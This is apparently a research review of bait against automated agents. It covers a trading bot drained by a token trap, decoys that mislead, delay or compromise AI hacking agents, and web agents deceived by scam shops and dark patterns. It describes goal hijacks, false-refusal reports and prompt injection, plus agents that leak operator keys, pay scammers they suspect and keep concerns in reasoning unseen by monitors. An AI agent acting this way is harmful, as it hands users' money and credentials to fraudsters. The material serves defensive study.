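Most of the earlier traps, including Salmonella and the honeypot tokens, took the victim's money at the first purchase, so a bot that bought and sold at a profit had probably not hit one. Here, the attacker paid for the profits that made the trades look safe, about $2 each in the trades with published figures. If all 423 approvals had earned the bot $2, the attacker would have paid out less than $850 to steal $7.5 million. The larger trades may have cost more, and fees added to the total.

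In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 offers are traps. Suppose 20 of the traps pay out at first, the other 180 take the money immediately, and every honest offer pays. After one win, the bot could be facing any of the 9,800 honest offers or the 20 traps that pay at first, so the chance of a trap has dropped from 2% to about 0.2%. That is still slightly above the 0.19% limit for the early trade.

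Neither a second win nor a fortieth should change the bot's estimate of the risk, because all 20 of the remaining traps keep paying out. A bot that lowered its estimate after every win would be counting the same evidence repeatedly, and its estimate would be lowest when the approvals were largest. A small win is also poor evidence that a large approval is safe, since an attacker has little reason to steal 0.6 WETH from a bot that may soon approve 92 WETH.

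JaredFromSubway may not have worked this way. CertiK and BlockSec both describe the early trades as building trust, but they infer this from transactions, not from the bot's decision-making code. A bot with no memory of past trades would also have accepted the larger offers, as long as each one looked profitable. In that case, the small trades mainly showed the attacker that the bait worked.

### Why simulation would not have caught it

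The bot could have simulated every trade accurately and still lost the money. Each baited trade left it with slightly more than it started with, so a simulation that measured profit would have shown one. The safeguard that cancels a real transaction when the bot's balance has fallen would not have stopped these trades either. Unlike in MEV phishing, where hostile code takes the money during the bot's own trade, someone else took the money later in a separate transaction that the bot had no chance to reject.

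Checking the simulation for leftover approvals might not have helped either. BlockSec thinks the attacker probably paid block builders to place the switching transaction in the same block as the bot's trade. A simulation run before that transaction would have shown the wrapper collecting its deposit and using up the approval. A reliable check therefore has to run inside the real transaction, after the trade, when it can still cancel the whole transaction.

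### The defences and their costs

BlockSec recommends that bots check after each operation that the approval has been used, and revoke whatever is left. This works even if the bot never recognises the trap. It costs some gas on every trade, which matters when the profit is $2, but it should block few honest trades, since a genuine wrapper takes the tokens it was approved to take. BlockSec adds that an unused approval after a seemingly successful trade is a strong sign of a malicious token. A bot that stopped trading when it found the first one could also have avoided the much larger approvals that followed.

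The usual advice about approval limits would have helped less. *A Top MEV Bot Was Drained of $7.5M*, from the cryptocurrency wallet maker imToken, tells users to approve roughly what a transaction needs instead of an unlimited amount. The bot seems to have done that already. A stricter cap of 10 WETH per contract would have reduced the WETH loss from about 1,475 to 160 across the same 16 contracts, but the attacker could have used more contracts. A cap on the total of all open approvals would have limited the loss however many contracts the attacker used, but the bot would have had to pass up any trade larger than the cap.

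A list of approved tokens and counterparties would have stopped the theft at the first trade, if the bot checked addresses rather than names. Anyone can name a contract "Wrapped Ether", and some of the contracts used in this theft had that name. With such a list, however, the bot couldn't enter a new market until someone had vetted it. imToken points out that the bot made its money through its speed and the breadth of assets it covered, and that the attacker exploited these strengths.

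BlockSec also suggests checking a fingerprint of a contract's code against known code. All 66 tokens had the same code, so recognising one would have exposed the others. But somebody still has to identify the first one, and an attacker can rewrite the code for the next victim.

Blockaid sells a defence called Cosigner, which checks each transaction against a firm's policy before the firm signs it. Cosigner can refuse approvals to contracts that Blockaid has flagged or that are not on the firm's list. Blockaid writes that Cosigner would have blocked the approvals before the first standing approval, because its network had flagged the attacker's contracts.

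That claim depends on the time of the flag. Blockaid's account places it before the final sweep and, elsewhere, "as the attack was unfolding", but doesn't give a time. CertiK's block numbers show that the attacker began using the switch about 54 minutes before the sweep, so a flag in the last few minutes would have come too late for many of the approvals. A policy that allowed only listed contracts would not have needed the flag, but the bot would again have missed trades. Blockaid gives no figures for missed trades or for the delay that the check adds.

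CertiK and BlockSec also sell security services, so neither is disinterested. But their explanation does less to help sell those services, because both firms trace the loss to a missing check in the bot's own contract, which the operator could have added without buying anything.

Even a fairly expensive check might have been worthwhile. According to Protos, the operator's two bots had made 6.4 million transactions. If each check had cost 10 cents, checking them all would have cost $640,000, less than a tenth of what the attacker took. That figure excludes the trades the bot would have lost to faster rivals, which only its operator could estimate.

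## Decoys for AI hacking agents, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent told to find a security flaw or a password will pursue whatever looks like one, so defenders can bait it with a decoy system, file or credential that no legitimate user has reason to touch. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put deliberately vulnerable servers online to catch autonomous AI hackers and give early warning of AI-powered attacks.

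By late 2026, defenders had many real intruders to catch. ARTEX, an open-source program released in July, lets a user name a target and some goals. A planning agent divides up the work, and other agents carry it out with ordinary hacking tools. Security teams can use it for penetration testing, or trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. But according to an FBI alert cited in David (2026), *ARTEX Honeypots*, malicious groups had used it since at least August, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but modified copies still circulate. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, counted 1,465 machines running exposed copies on the internet in November.

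These intruders are easy to bait because checking a false lead usually costs them little. If a real flaw is worth $500 to an intruder and checking a lead costs $1 in language model fees, then under the acceptance rule used for trading bots, the intruder should check any lead with less than a 99.8% (500/501) chance of being fake. Cisco Talos' *AI powered honeypots turning the tables on malicious AI agents* adds that AI-driven attacks often put speed before stealth, which makes them easier to trick.

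Decoys help defenders by making false leads more expensive for an intruder. If touching a decoy sets off an alarm that ends a $500 attack, the share of false leads the intruder can tolerate drops from 99.8% to 50%. These alarms are easy to act on because honest users have no reason to trigger them. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 staged attacks by a modified ARTEX on a replica of a company's cloud account. Every attack touched a decoy, and with five of the six language models, the median time to first touch was under five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in results like these.

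### Wasting the intruder's time

Golinelli and colleagues measured how much extra work false leads create. Their framework, AgentLSD, uses hacking puzzles in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a small website to recover a secret string called a flag. Six models tried 11 puzzles without traps and recovered the flag in 41% of 330 attempts. They then ran 3,061 trials with one trap each, leaving the flaw and its solution unchanged. They reported results for the five puzzles the models solved most often.

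| Kind of trap | What it does | Effect on flags recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Presents a decoy, such as a fake administrator page, as the next objective | Large |
| Exploration bait | Advertises a tempting file or address | Large |
| False validation | Makes a wrong answer look confirmed | Moderate |
| False authority | Makes a misleading hint look official | Small, but based on one trap |
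| Time sink | Invites extra work of little value | Small |

Goal hijacks are close to prompt injection because they try to replace the agent's objective. Exploration bait better fits the definition of a bait opportunity, and it was about as effective. Either kind stopped GPT-OSS 120B, the most vulnerable model, from recovering roughly half to two thirds of the flags it otherwise could.

The traps usually only slowed the agents down. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns (calls to the language model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens (pieces of the text in which a model works through a problem). The traps rarely stopped Gemma-4 31B from finding a flag, but one fake error page added 39 turns to a puzzle that normally took it about 10.

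These figures are rough because the researchers ran each combination only five times and did no significance tests. They also didn't test a control page with harmless text added, so some of the extra work may have come from having more to read, although they expect this effect to be small.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports longer delays across 773 attacks staged in Amazon's cloud service, each limited to two hours. One of its nine traps gave agents encrypted material to crack. This trap raised the model GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but all ten attacks still reached it. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra spent 81 minutes per attack instead of 9, and the average model bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77.

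Delay helps most when someone is responding to an alarm. If no one is, an intruder willing to pay another $16 can wait. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once.

### Keeping the intruder away from the real target

If an intruder can still reach the real flaw, a decoy protects it only as long as the intruder prefers the decoy. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tried to keep the intruder interested by faking progress. Their web application had a real flaw at one address and a decoy at another. When an agent probed the decoy, a language model wrote replies consistent with the agent's earlier requests and with the real application. As the probes became more focused, the replies gave stronger signs that the attack was working.

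The AgentTrap defence was tested against eight publicly available hacking programs, each with two language models and three attempts per model. Without a defence, 46 of the 48 attacks exploited the real flaw. A decoy that always gave the same reply reduced this to 44, and AgentTrap reduced it to 38. But AgentTrap made no difference for 11 of the 16 combinations of program and model, and five of the eight attacks it prevented came from two programs running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With three attempts per combination and only one real flaw, the experiment can't show much about other targets.

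In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to identify intruders and then divert them from the real target. Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attacker might strike. A second agent plans fake pages, fake credentials and hints that lead to them. During an attack, a simple program with no language model watches each visitor. Once a visitor opens a decoy, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the listed places, the program sends all their later requests to a separate copy of the application that contains a fake secret. Planning cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application.

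The main test set was CVE-Bench, whose 40 tasks use known flaws in real web applications. The researchers developed the defence on these tasks against Claude Opus 4.8, then tried ARTEX on the same tasks and on 20 new ones.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real target compromised without decoys | Real target compromised with decoys | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
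| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column shows that many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but against the copy. A more elaborate version of the defence, in which a language model added new decoys during the attack, also stopped ARTEX from compromising any real target and reduced Opus's successes to one.

The true success rates may be higher than the zeros in the table. Nine of the 40 ARTEX runs in the second row were invalid, mostly because agents used a forbidden web tool, though none of those nine compromised the target either. Of the tasks that ARTEX had solved without decoys, 30 also had a valid run with decoys. Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

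It is also unclear how much of the protection came from bait. In 28 of the 51 valid runs with the simpler defence, the program detected ARTEX when it attacked a place on the list, before ARTEX touched any decoy. Roh and colleagues did not test simply blocking confirmed attackers, so the results don't show that diverting them to a copy works better.

The decoys were most useful when the planning agent's list left out the place with the real flaw. The list included that place in only 22 of 39 applications. ARTEX had compromised six of the other 17 without decoys, but with decoys in place it either took one or attacked another listed place first in all six. Before opening a decoy in one of these runs, it sent 31,409 requests to an address that did not exist.

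The arrangement also depends on recognising the same visitor from one request to the next. This was easy in the experiment because the attacker had a separate connection, but a real intruder could change its address and start again as a new visitor. Mistaking a customer for an attacker would harm the customer, because the program never moves anyone back to the real site. The program never made this mistake with a simulated visitor in 117 runs, but that visitor only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything.

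Roh and colleagues trace the idea of moving a suspected attacker to a copy back to a 2005 design. They also describe AgentSnare, another 2026 system, which lures agents into a decoy machine run by a language model. Its developers reported no real compromises in three attempts at each of 15 CVE-Bench tasks. The real flaw stays reachable, so AgentSnare's safety depends on the agent continuing to pursue the bait instead.

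One of Tracebit's traps exploited agents' suspicion of bait rather than their pursuit of a goal. It was a fake security report that listed real weaknesses and labelled them as decoys. Across four of the models, the number of attacks that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, and Tracebit found that some agents believed the report and stopped early. For the intruder, these were false refusals, because the weaknesses were real. Teaching an agent to avoid anything that might be bait therefore gives an adversary another way to control it. The fake report did not work on every model. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* notes that Astra reached objectives sooner when the report was present, perhaps because the list also showed it where to look.

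### What an intruder can lose

AgentTrap could also obtain an API key, a password that one program uses to access another, from the intruder. Once an agent was persistently pursuing the decoy, the decoy presented such a key as a requirement for privileged access. In 9 of the 48 attacks, the agent found its operator's key on the computer it was running on and sent it to the defender. This is partly prompt injection, because the decoy requests the key, but it also relies on the agents' own goal, because they sent the key as something that might make their attack work.

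All nine cases involved two programs, CAI and PentestAgent. CAI instructs its model to check replies for malicious content, but this didn't protect it when the request looked like part of the attack. Three other programs, all running Claude models, recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. A fourth, Strix, runs its hacking tools in an isolated environment that can't reach the key. Wang and colleagues point out that this protects the key even if the model is deceived.

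The security firm NebuSec went further in ArtexPot, a set of seven decoys for ARTEX that it published in November 2026. According to David's summary of the laboratory results, six of the decoys got NebuSec's own code to run inside ARTEX's container, the enclosed software environment where its agents work, in 33 of 36 runs. Most succeeded in under three minutes. The seventh succeeded in all 8 of its runs. None of the decoys used prompt injection, and NebuSec's 8 attempts at direct prompt injection all failed.

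NebuSec counted a run as a success only if it completed four separate tasks using code written after the connection opened. Getting the agent's computer to contact the decoy was not enough. The firm tested two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, three times on each of the first six decoys. It designed the seventh using what it had learned from those 36 runs, so that decoy's perfect score shows how well an attacker can do after adapting to a familiar target. All the tests used one version of ARTEX with its default settings, and other versions may behave differently.

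In that version, all agents shared one container and had full administrative rights and unrestricted internet access. The container also held the operator's API key, the database password and the key that secured the control panel. An agent that opened one bad file therefore put all of these at risk, much as the JaredFromSubway bot risked far more than the value of a single trade.

David recommends running each task in its own disposable environment, with no secrets and restricted network access. These measures reduce an agent's exposure, as does capping a trading bot's approvals.

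NebuSec released ArtexPot for research and demonstration only. It warned that breaking into an attacker's computer without permission is illegal in many countries, which limits ordinary companies' use of this kind of decoy. Alarms and isolated copies avoid this legal problem because they stay on the defender's own systems.

### How the effect varies between models

In Tracebit's October 2026 tests, agents across all seven models reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 attacks without the nine traps and in 13 of 70 with them. Results differed greatly between models. A month later, Tracebit published results for the same traps against AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX. AntiFox reached an objective in 58 of 60 attacks without the traps and in 11 of 59 with them.

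| Model | October tests, with traps | Inside AntiFox, with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 | not tested |
| GLM | 2 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Astra resisted the traps best in October, but it was the only model that never reached an objective in AntiFox. Astra's drop from 8 in 10 to 0 in 10 is very unlikely to be chance, although GLM's change could be. The program that surrounds a model, including its instructions and tools, may therefore matter as much as the model, so a trap that stops a model in one program may not stop it in another.

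Tracebit found that a test environment can distort the results. While the firm was building its environment, some agents noticed that the cloud service was fake, and others found access left behind by earlier agents. Some completed attacks that the scoring program missed. The firm now starts each run in a fresh environment and aims for ten runs per model and technique, which is too few to measure small differences.

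In the AgentLSD results, models also differ in what happens after they take the bait, which here means sending at least one request to a decoy.

| Model | Trapped runs in which it took the bait | Solved the puzzle after taking it | Solved the puzzle otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek took the bait most often but was affected least, because it usually moved on. GPT-OSS 120B kept exploring for a median of about 14 steps, compared with about 4 for the other two models. The decoys may not explain all of the gap in its success rate, since an agent that is already stuck has more reason to try one. How soon an agent gives up on a false lead still seems to matter more than whether it follows one, at least when exploring it only wastes time. Giving up quickly would help little against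 ArtexPot, where a single mistake could hand over control of the agent's container.

### Intruders that recognise decoys

An agent can recognise one decoy and still be fooled by another. Roh and colleagues told every attacker to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and check them against the application's behaviour. ARTEX nevertheless reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working attack. In five of the 30 reports, ARTEX labelled a different item as a decoy. In one case, it concluded that a leaked administrator password was fake because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file as real. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

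When ARTEX did treat a lead as a possible trap, it was usually because testing the lead had given inconsistent results. In one case, it rejected an address because the address returned the same secret every time and reported success even for a connection to a closed port. Such inconsistencies are better evidence of a trap than attractiveness is, because a real secret would look just as attractive.

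According to David, NebuSec found that three of its decoys worked even though ARTEX had noticed the danger, because the credentials they offered were real and valuable. Taking that risk might be reasonable for an agent with nothing to lose, but ARTEX could lose its operator's keys. Its mistake may have been to ignore its own exposure rather than to misjudge the decoys.

Tracebit argues, while admitting its bias, that it will be very difficult to train a model that attacks effectively and resists deception, because finding a way in requires curiosity about unfamiliar things. It also reports that more capable models are already harder to deceive, and expects its published research to end up in models' training data. Roh and colleagues cite work in which prompting alone made agents good at spotting honeypots.

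Decoys may remain useful as alarms after their other benefits fade. A decoy can raise an alarm the first time an intruder touches it, but it wastes the intruder's time only if the intruder stays. Even a suspicious intruder often has to touch something to find out whether it is real, and DeepSeek's results in AgentLSD show that a model can touch many decoys and still recover well from them.

### The danger to authorised testers

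Companies also use AI agents to find weaknesses in their own or their clients' systems, and these agents can take the same bait. The agents in AgentLSD were solving legitimate puzzles, and Golinelli and colleagues considered an adversary who expects a security agent to investigate. A forged log entry saying that a problem had already been fixed could end an investigation without giving the agent any instructions.

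If an authorised tester had produced ARTEX's reports, the client would have wasted time investigating secrets that did not exist. Tracebit's fake report could do more harm, because an agent that believed it would miss real weaknesses that someone else could find. The operator of a hostile website could use a trap like NebuSec's against an honest tester running the same version of ARTEX to reach any client passwords stored in the same container.

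Isolation limits what a hostile target can steal, but it doesn't prevent false findings. To guard against those, Golinelli and colleagues suggest that agents track where each piece of evidence came from, require independent evidence before accepting a success or changing goals, and drop leads that repeatedly produce nothing. Their puzzles already included one such check, a separate service that verified every flag. It kept fake flags from counting as successes, but the agents still wasted effort on them. The researchers did not test the other measures.

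## Web agents on fraudulent and deceptive pages, 2025 to 2026

An agent that shops or fills in forms for someone meets the same fraudulent pages that people do, but it has less reason to expect hostility than an agent that tests security. In 2025 the security company Guardio tested this with Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*, Guardio used another AI to build a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked for an Apple Watch. Comet bought the watch and handed over payment details, even though the logo and web address were obviously wrong.

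The shop was the simplest form of bait because it offered exactly what the user wanted. Guardio's *Scamlexity* also covers a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo and a third page that used hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection. These tests show that such failures happen, but not how often. Several larger experiments have since tried to measure their frequency.

### Google DeepMind's six classes of trap

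*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts traps by the part of the agent's work they attack. Most of its classes are not bait in the sense used here.

| Class | What it attacks | Is it bait? |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | No, it hides commands in a page or image |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Partly, since slanted wording can make a bad option look good |
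| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Mostly not, though a planted false record could make later bait more convincing |
| Behavioural control | Actions | No, it gives the agent explicit commands |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | One type is, the congestion trap |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | No, the agent is used against its supervisor |

Semantic manipulation includes praise such as "the industry-standard solution", which can bias a comparison without telling the agent to do anything. It also includes harmful instructions disguised as a security exercise, which are closer to prompt injection.

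A congestion trap advertises something scarce that many agents want, such as an empty road or a cheap, high-quality stock. If the agents are similar, they all go for it at once, and the rush causes the damage. Franklin and colleagues cite attacks that fed navigation apps false traffic data from nonexistent drivers and steered real drivers into a jam.

An ordinary fraudulent shop does not clearly fit any of the six classes. An agent can lose money to one even if it reads the page correctly, reasons sensibly about price and follows only its user's commands.

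The evidence for the classes is also uneven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper, however, describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical than the others, and notes that many kinds of trap have no standard test.

### AgentBait and a module that checks the agent's actions

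*When Bots Take the Bait* tested five open-source programs that let a language model control a browser. All five ran GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model from 2024. Wu and colleagues built 500 tasks around shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email. Each page was designed to get the agent to grant a permission, download a file, or give away personal or financial information. The earlier example of a survey that offers a prize draw and asks for a bank card number comes from this paper.

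The attacks, which the paper calls AgentBait, succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, ranging from 63% to 72% across the five programs. The pages used five kinds of inducement.

| Inducement | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Context integration | One "final step" at the end of a form | 76.0% |
| Trusted entity | A request that appears to come from a colleague or a bank | 75.8% |
| Reward | A bigger prize for completing another step | 69.8% |
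| Social proof | A claim that 98% of users have agreed | 65.2% |
| Urgency | A demand to act immediately | 62.6% |

Reward is the closest to a bait opportunity, and it worked about as well as average. Agents were more likely to follow a step that looked like part of their task.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the inducements. In a follow-up experiment on a course registration form, the attack succeeded 55% of the time with no added text and 78% of the time with the sentence "Please proceed with the following steps to complete course A registration". Many of these agents apparently filled in whatever a form asked for. The main experiment had no such comparison, but some of its 67.5% success rate probably has the same explanation.

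The paper's defence is a module called Supervisor, which sits between the agent's decision and the browser. Before an action goes through, Supervisor compares the page with the information the agent already has, so a form that sends a job application to hrs@company.com fails if the user gave the address as hr@company.com. It also compares the action with the user's goal. It infers from the request which kinds of action the task needs and how sensitive the information involved is allowed to be, and blocks anything beyond that.

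Supervisor cut the attacks' success rate by 78% on average, which would lower a 67.5% success rate to about 15%. On 500 harmless tasks, the completion rate fell from 81.7% to 79.0%, and tasks took 7.7% longer. The next best defence, AGrail, cut the attacks' success rate by 64% but lowered the completion rate to 72.4%.

These results somewhat overstate how well Supervisor would work in practice. In three of the five patterns that Wu and colleagues tested, the agent's instructions contained a fact that the page contradicted, which gave the module a specific contradiction to detect. Users rarely supply such facts. Even when they do, Supervisor can miss the contradiction. In one case, it let through a page offering an extra 30% off Apple products, even though the instructions stated that authorised sellers never discount them. Nobody tested Supervisor against an attacker who knew how it worked.

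The paper's definition of AgentBait also excludes a fraudulent shop that trades under its own name and offers what the user asked for. An attack counts only if the page contradicts what the agent knows or the harmful action goes beyond the user's goal. Guardio's fake shop might count because of its address. Supervisor can use an outside service to check links, but this option was off in the experiments.

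### Dark patterns and more capable models

Legitimate businesses also build pages that steer customers against their interests, using tricks known as dark patterns. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 600 artificial tasks and 100 taken from real websites. Some of the tricks, such as adding an extra item to the basket without asking, don't need to attract the agent. Others are small baits, such as false claims of popularity or a fake sale. In one task, two air fryers cost $882.90 each, and an agent chose the one advertised as marked down from $1,669.99.

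On the artificial tasks, the tricks worked on the six agents between 60% and 79% of the time, compared with 31% for 200 human participants who had not been warned about them. The agents performed almost perfectly on the same pages without the tricks. Fake popularity and similar social cues worked on people 18% of the time and on most of the agents about 90% of the time.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, which they call an "inverse scaling law". They tested this in three ways.

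| What changed | Dark pattern worked | Agent reached the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL, from the smallest to the largest of four sizes | 38.5% to 73.7% | 11.7% to 38.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 256 to 16,384 tokens of reasoning | 37.6% to 71.2% | 16.4% to 26.9% |
| OpenAI's o3, from less to more reasoning effort | no clear change | no clear change |

Larger models may fail more often partly because they get further through the task. As the last column shows, the smallest Qwen model neither reached the goal nor triggered the trick in at least half of its runs, and an agent that gets lost before the checkout can't buy the wrong thing there. The main results also don't show failures rising steadily with capability. In the same browsing program, GPT-5 fell for 71% of the tricks and the older GPT-4o for 79%. Even so, the more capable agents in these experiments were far less resistant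 to the tricks than people.

More reasoning sometimes directly hurt performance. With little room to reason, Gemini closed a pop-up for "Air Fryer B", dismissed it as marketing and bought a different model. With much more room, it also closed the pop-up but later treated the advertisement as "a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and bought Air Fryer B.

Adding a description of dark patterns to the agent's instructions reduced the patterns' success by an average of 12%, and having a second model point out suspicious parts of the page reduced it by 29%. Both defenses helped most against urgency and social proof, where the trick is plainly visible. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested seven deceptive patterns, including targeted advertisements and redirection to another site, and also found that warnings in the instructions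 were often not enough.

### ScamWorld

A scam site may deliver nothing, whereas a dark pattern usually leaves the customer with some product, even if it is the wrong one. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from AgentBait's, rebuilt 363 scam websites to see what agents would do on them. They started with 88,009 web addresses reported by victims, watchdogs and authorities, and recovered what they could from the live web and from archives. The final set covers 26 languages and includes fake shops, investment platforms, job offers and loans. The team also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way.

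On real scam sites, the fraud often becomes apparent only after payment, when the goods never arrive, and no agent could detect that in advance. Before the decisive step, every ScamWorld site therefore shows a red flag, such as a rental deposit that goes to a private individual and doesn't count towards the rent. About half the original pages already showed at least part of their red flag, and the researchers added the rest based on how that kind of fraud works. This makes the test fairer, but probably easier than detecting scams on the open web.

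Six models each attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites, once per task. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final action, such as paying or entering a password, regardless of what it said about the site. It counted as detecting the scam if it warned the user and did not take that action. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the agents whether each site was a scam.

| Model | Deceived | Detected the scam | Completed legitimate tasks | Recognised scams when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
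|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Luna's lead over Haiku is smaller than it looks. Both detected the same share of scams, and most of the difference in deception comes from tasks that Luna left unfinished without giving a warning.

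Most of these models are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. ScamWorld also has no human comparison. Some agents suspected they were being tested. Gemini speculated about this in 70% of its episodes, but excluding all such episodes changed no model's rate by more than 8 percentage points.

Just over half the scam sites deceived none of the models, while the hardest fifth accounted for 67% of the deceptions. The hardest sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. Sites that used their own plausible brand name had more than twice the odds of deceiving a model as sites that imitated someone else's.

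### Payments and passwords

In ScamWorld, agents went along with 28% of payment scams but only 2% of scams aimed at login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They paid 22% of the time even when the money was going to a private individual. When the user's request contained a password, one-time code or wallet recovery phrase, no agent submitted it.

A likely reason is that developers have trained models to guard secrets. The AgentBait results are consistent with this, since GPT-4o refused most often when a page asked for sensitive identifiers and seldom when it asked for a permission. A shopping agent that could not make payments would be useless, so it has to judge each payment by its terms.

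Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, gave four models a fictional user's details, including a social security number, a payment card and a password, and sent the agents to 91 fake sites. With no guidance about privacy, the agents submitted critical information in 54% to 93% of sessions, depending on the model, so the 2% figure is not a general measure of how safe passwords are with agents. The models were older than ScamWorld's, some of the pages contained injected instructions, and the agents carried a full set of personal details for filling in forms, any of which could explain the gap.

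*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve recent models on plain sites with no injections, hidden text or dark patterns. Leading models still gave away sensitive data on some of the sites, even when explicitly told not to share it, so model age and injected instructions can't fully explain these failures.

### A return of 8000%

One ScamWorld site promised a total return of 8000% after 450 days and showed a fabricated endorsement from Elon Musk. The user asked to activate a plan with $200, and five of the six models accepted it. One agent clicked through two dialogs, the second warning that the investment could not be cancelled, and confirmed the payment without ever mentioning a risk in its messages.

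If the promise were true, the $200 would become $16,000. An agent that believed this and used the acceptance rule from earlier would invest unless it put the chance of a trap above 98.75%. But practically no honest investment pays 80 times the stake in 15 months, so the promise is almost conclusive evidence of fraud. An agent that applies the rule without raising its estimate of the chance of a trap to reflect this will accept almost any offer if the promised gain is large enough.

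This site's result fits a broader pattern in ScamWorld, where investment scams deceived the agents 34% of the time, more than any other family of fraud. Prize scams, which also promise something for nothing, succeeded only about 9% of the time. Perhaps the models' training data contains so many warnings about fake prizes that they recognise these scams, whereas an investment form looks routine. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because some prize scams ask for personal details instead of money, and agents protect personal details better.

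In another case, an agent paid a fee of 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles. Even if the site had paid the bonus, the user would have lost 100 roubles, so the agent could have seen the problem without suspecting the site.

### Recognising a scam and paying anyway

When asked directly, the agents in ScamWorld identified 97% of the scam sites and 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. In 220 of the 492 episodes in which an agent was deceived (45%), it had named a specific risk on the site before taking the final action. For example, one agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner but still sent it.

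Asking an agent directly about fraud makes fraud easier to recognize, because the agent is alerted to the possibility and has nothing else to do. Wu and colleagues caution that the 97% doesn't prove that the agents had noticed the same risks while working. The agents' understanding was also shallower than the figure suggests. On a sample of 80 sites, they usually pointed to signs such as fake reviews or seals, but they explained how the scam worked on only a third to a half of the sites, depending on the model. An agent needs to understand how the scam works to decide whether a particular payment is safe.

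The 220 episodes are stronger evidence that a model can recognise a problem without acting on it, because the concern came up during the task. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but in none of the messages it wrote alongside its actions. A person or program monitoring only those messages would have missed it.

Other tests have also found that agents submit information to sites they suspect. Roy and colleagues' strongest instruction told agents to stop before submitting anything and consider whether the site was safe. Agents that called a site suspicious still submitted critical information in 36% of sessions, compared with 66% when they voiced no suspicion. One agent, built on the Llama 4 Scout model, submitted the social security number and card details before concluding, "I strongly suspect that this website is a scam".

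The password manager company 1Password reports that in its own test, one of the most capable models went from checking an inbox to typing a real password into a fake login page within ten seconds. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* notes that some models identify such pages almost perfectly when asked.

Further investigation doesn't seem to explain why some agents stopped. Only 5% of successful detections in ScamWorld involved opening a page with terms, reviews, contact details or company information, compared with 3% of deceptions. Nearly half of the detections came before the decisive evidence was on screen, which suggests that many agents were reacting to the general look of a site. One exception was an agent asked to buy an online course, which followed the fine print to the terms, found a hidden subscription of $29 a month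 and stopped before paying.

### The user's request as permission

Wu and colleagues think that agents often went ahead because they took the user's request as permission for whatever the site demanded. Of the 354 deceived agents that voiced a concern, 317 gave the request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee, as long as the total stayed under it. In 1,230 of the 1,700 cases where agents detected a scam, they said that the request did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

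This reading fits bait well. The user wants a flat, the site offers one, and the deposit looks like a step towards getting it. If the agent thinks its job is to complete the purchase, it treats a strange condition as something to report or work around rather than a reason to reconsider.

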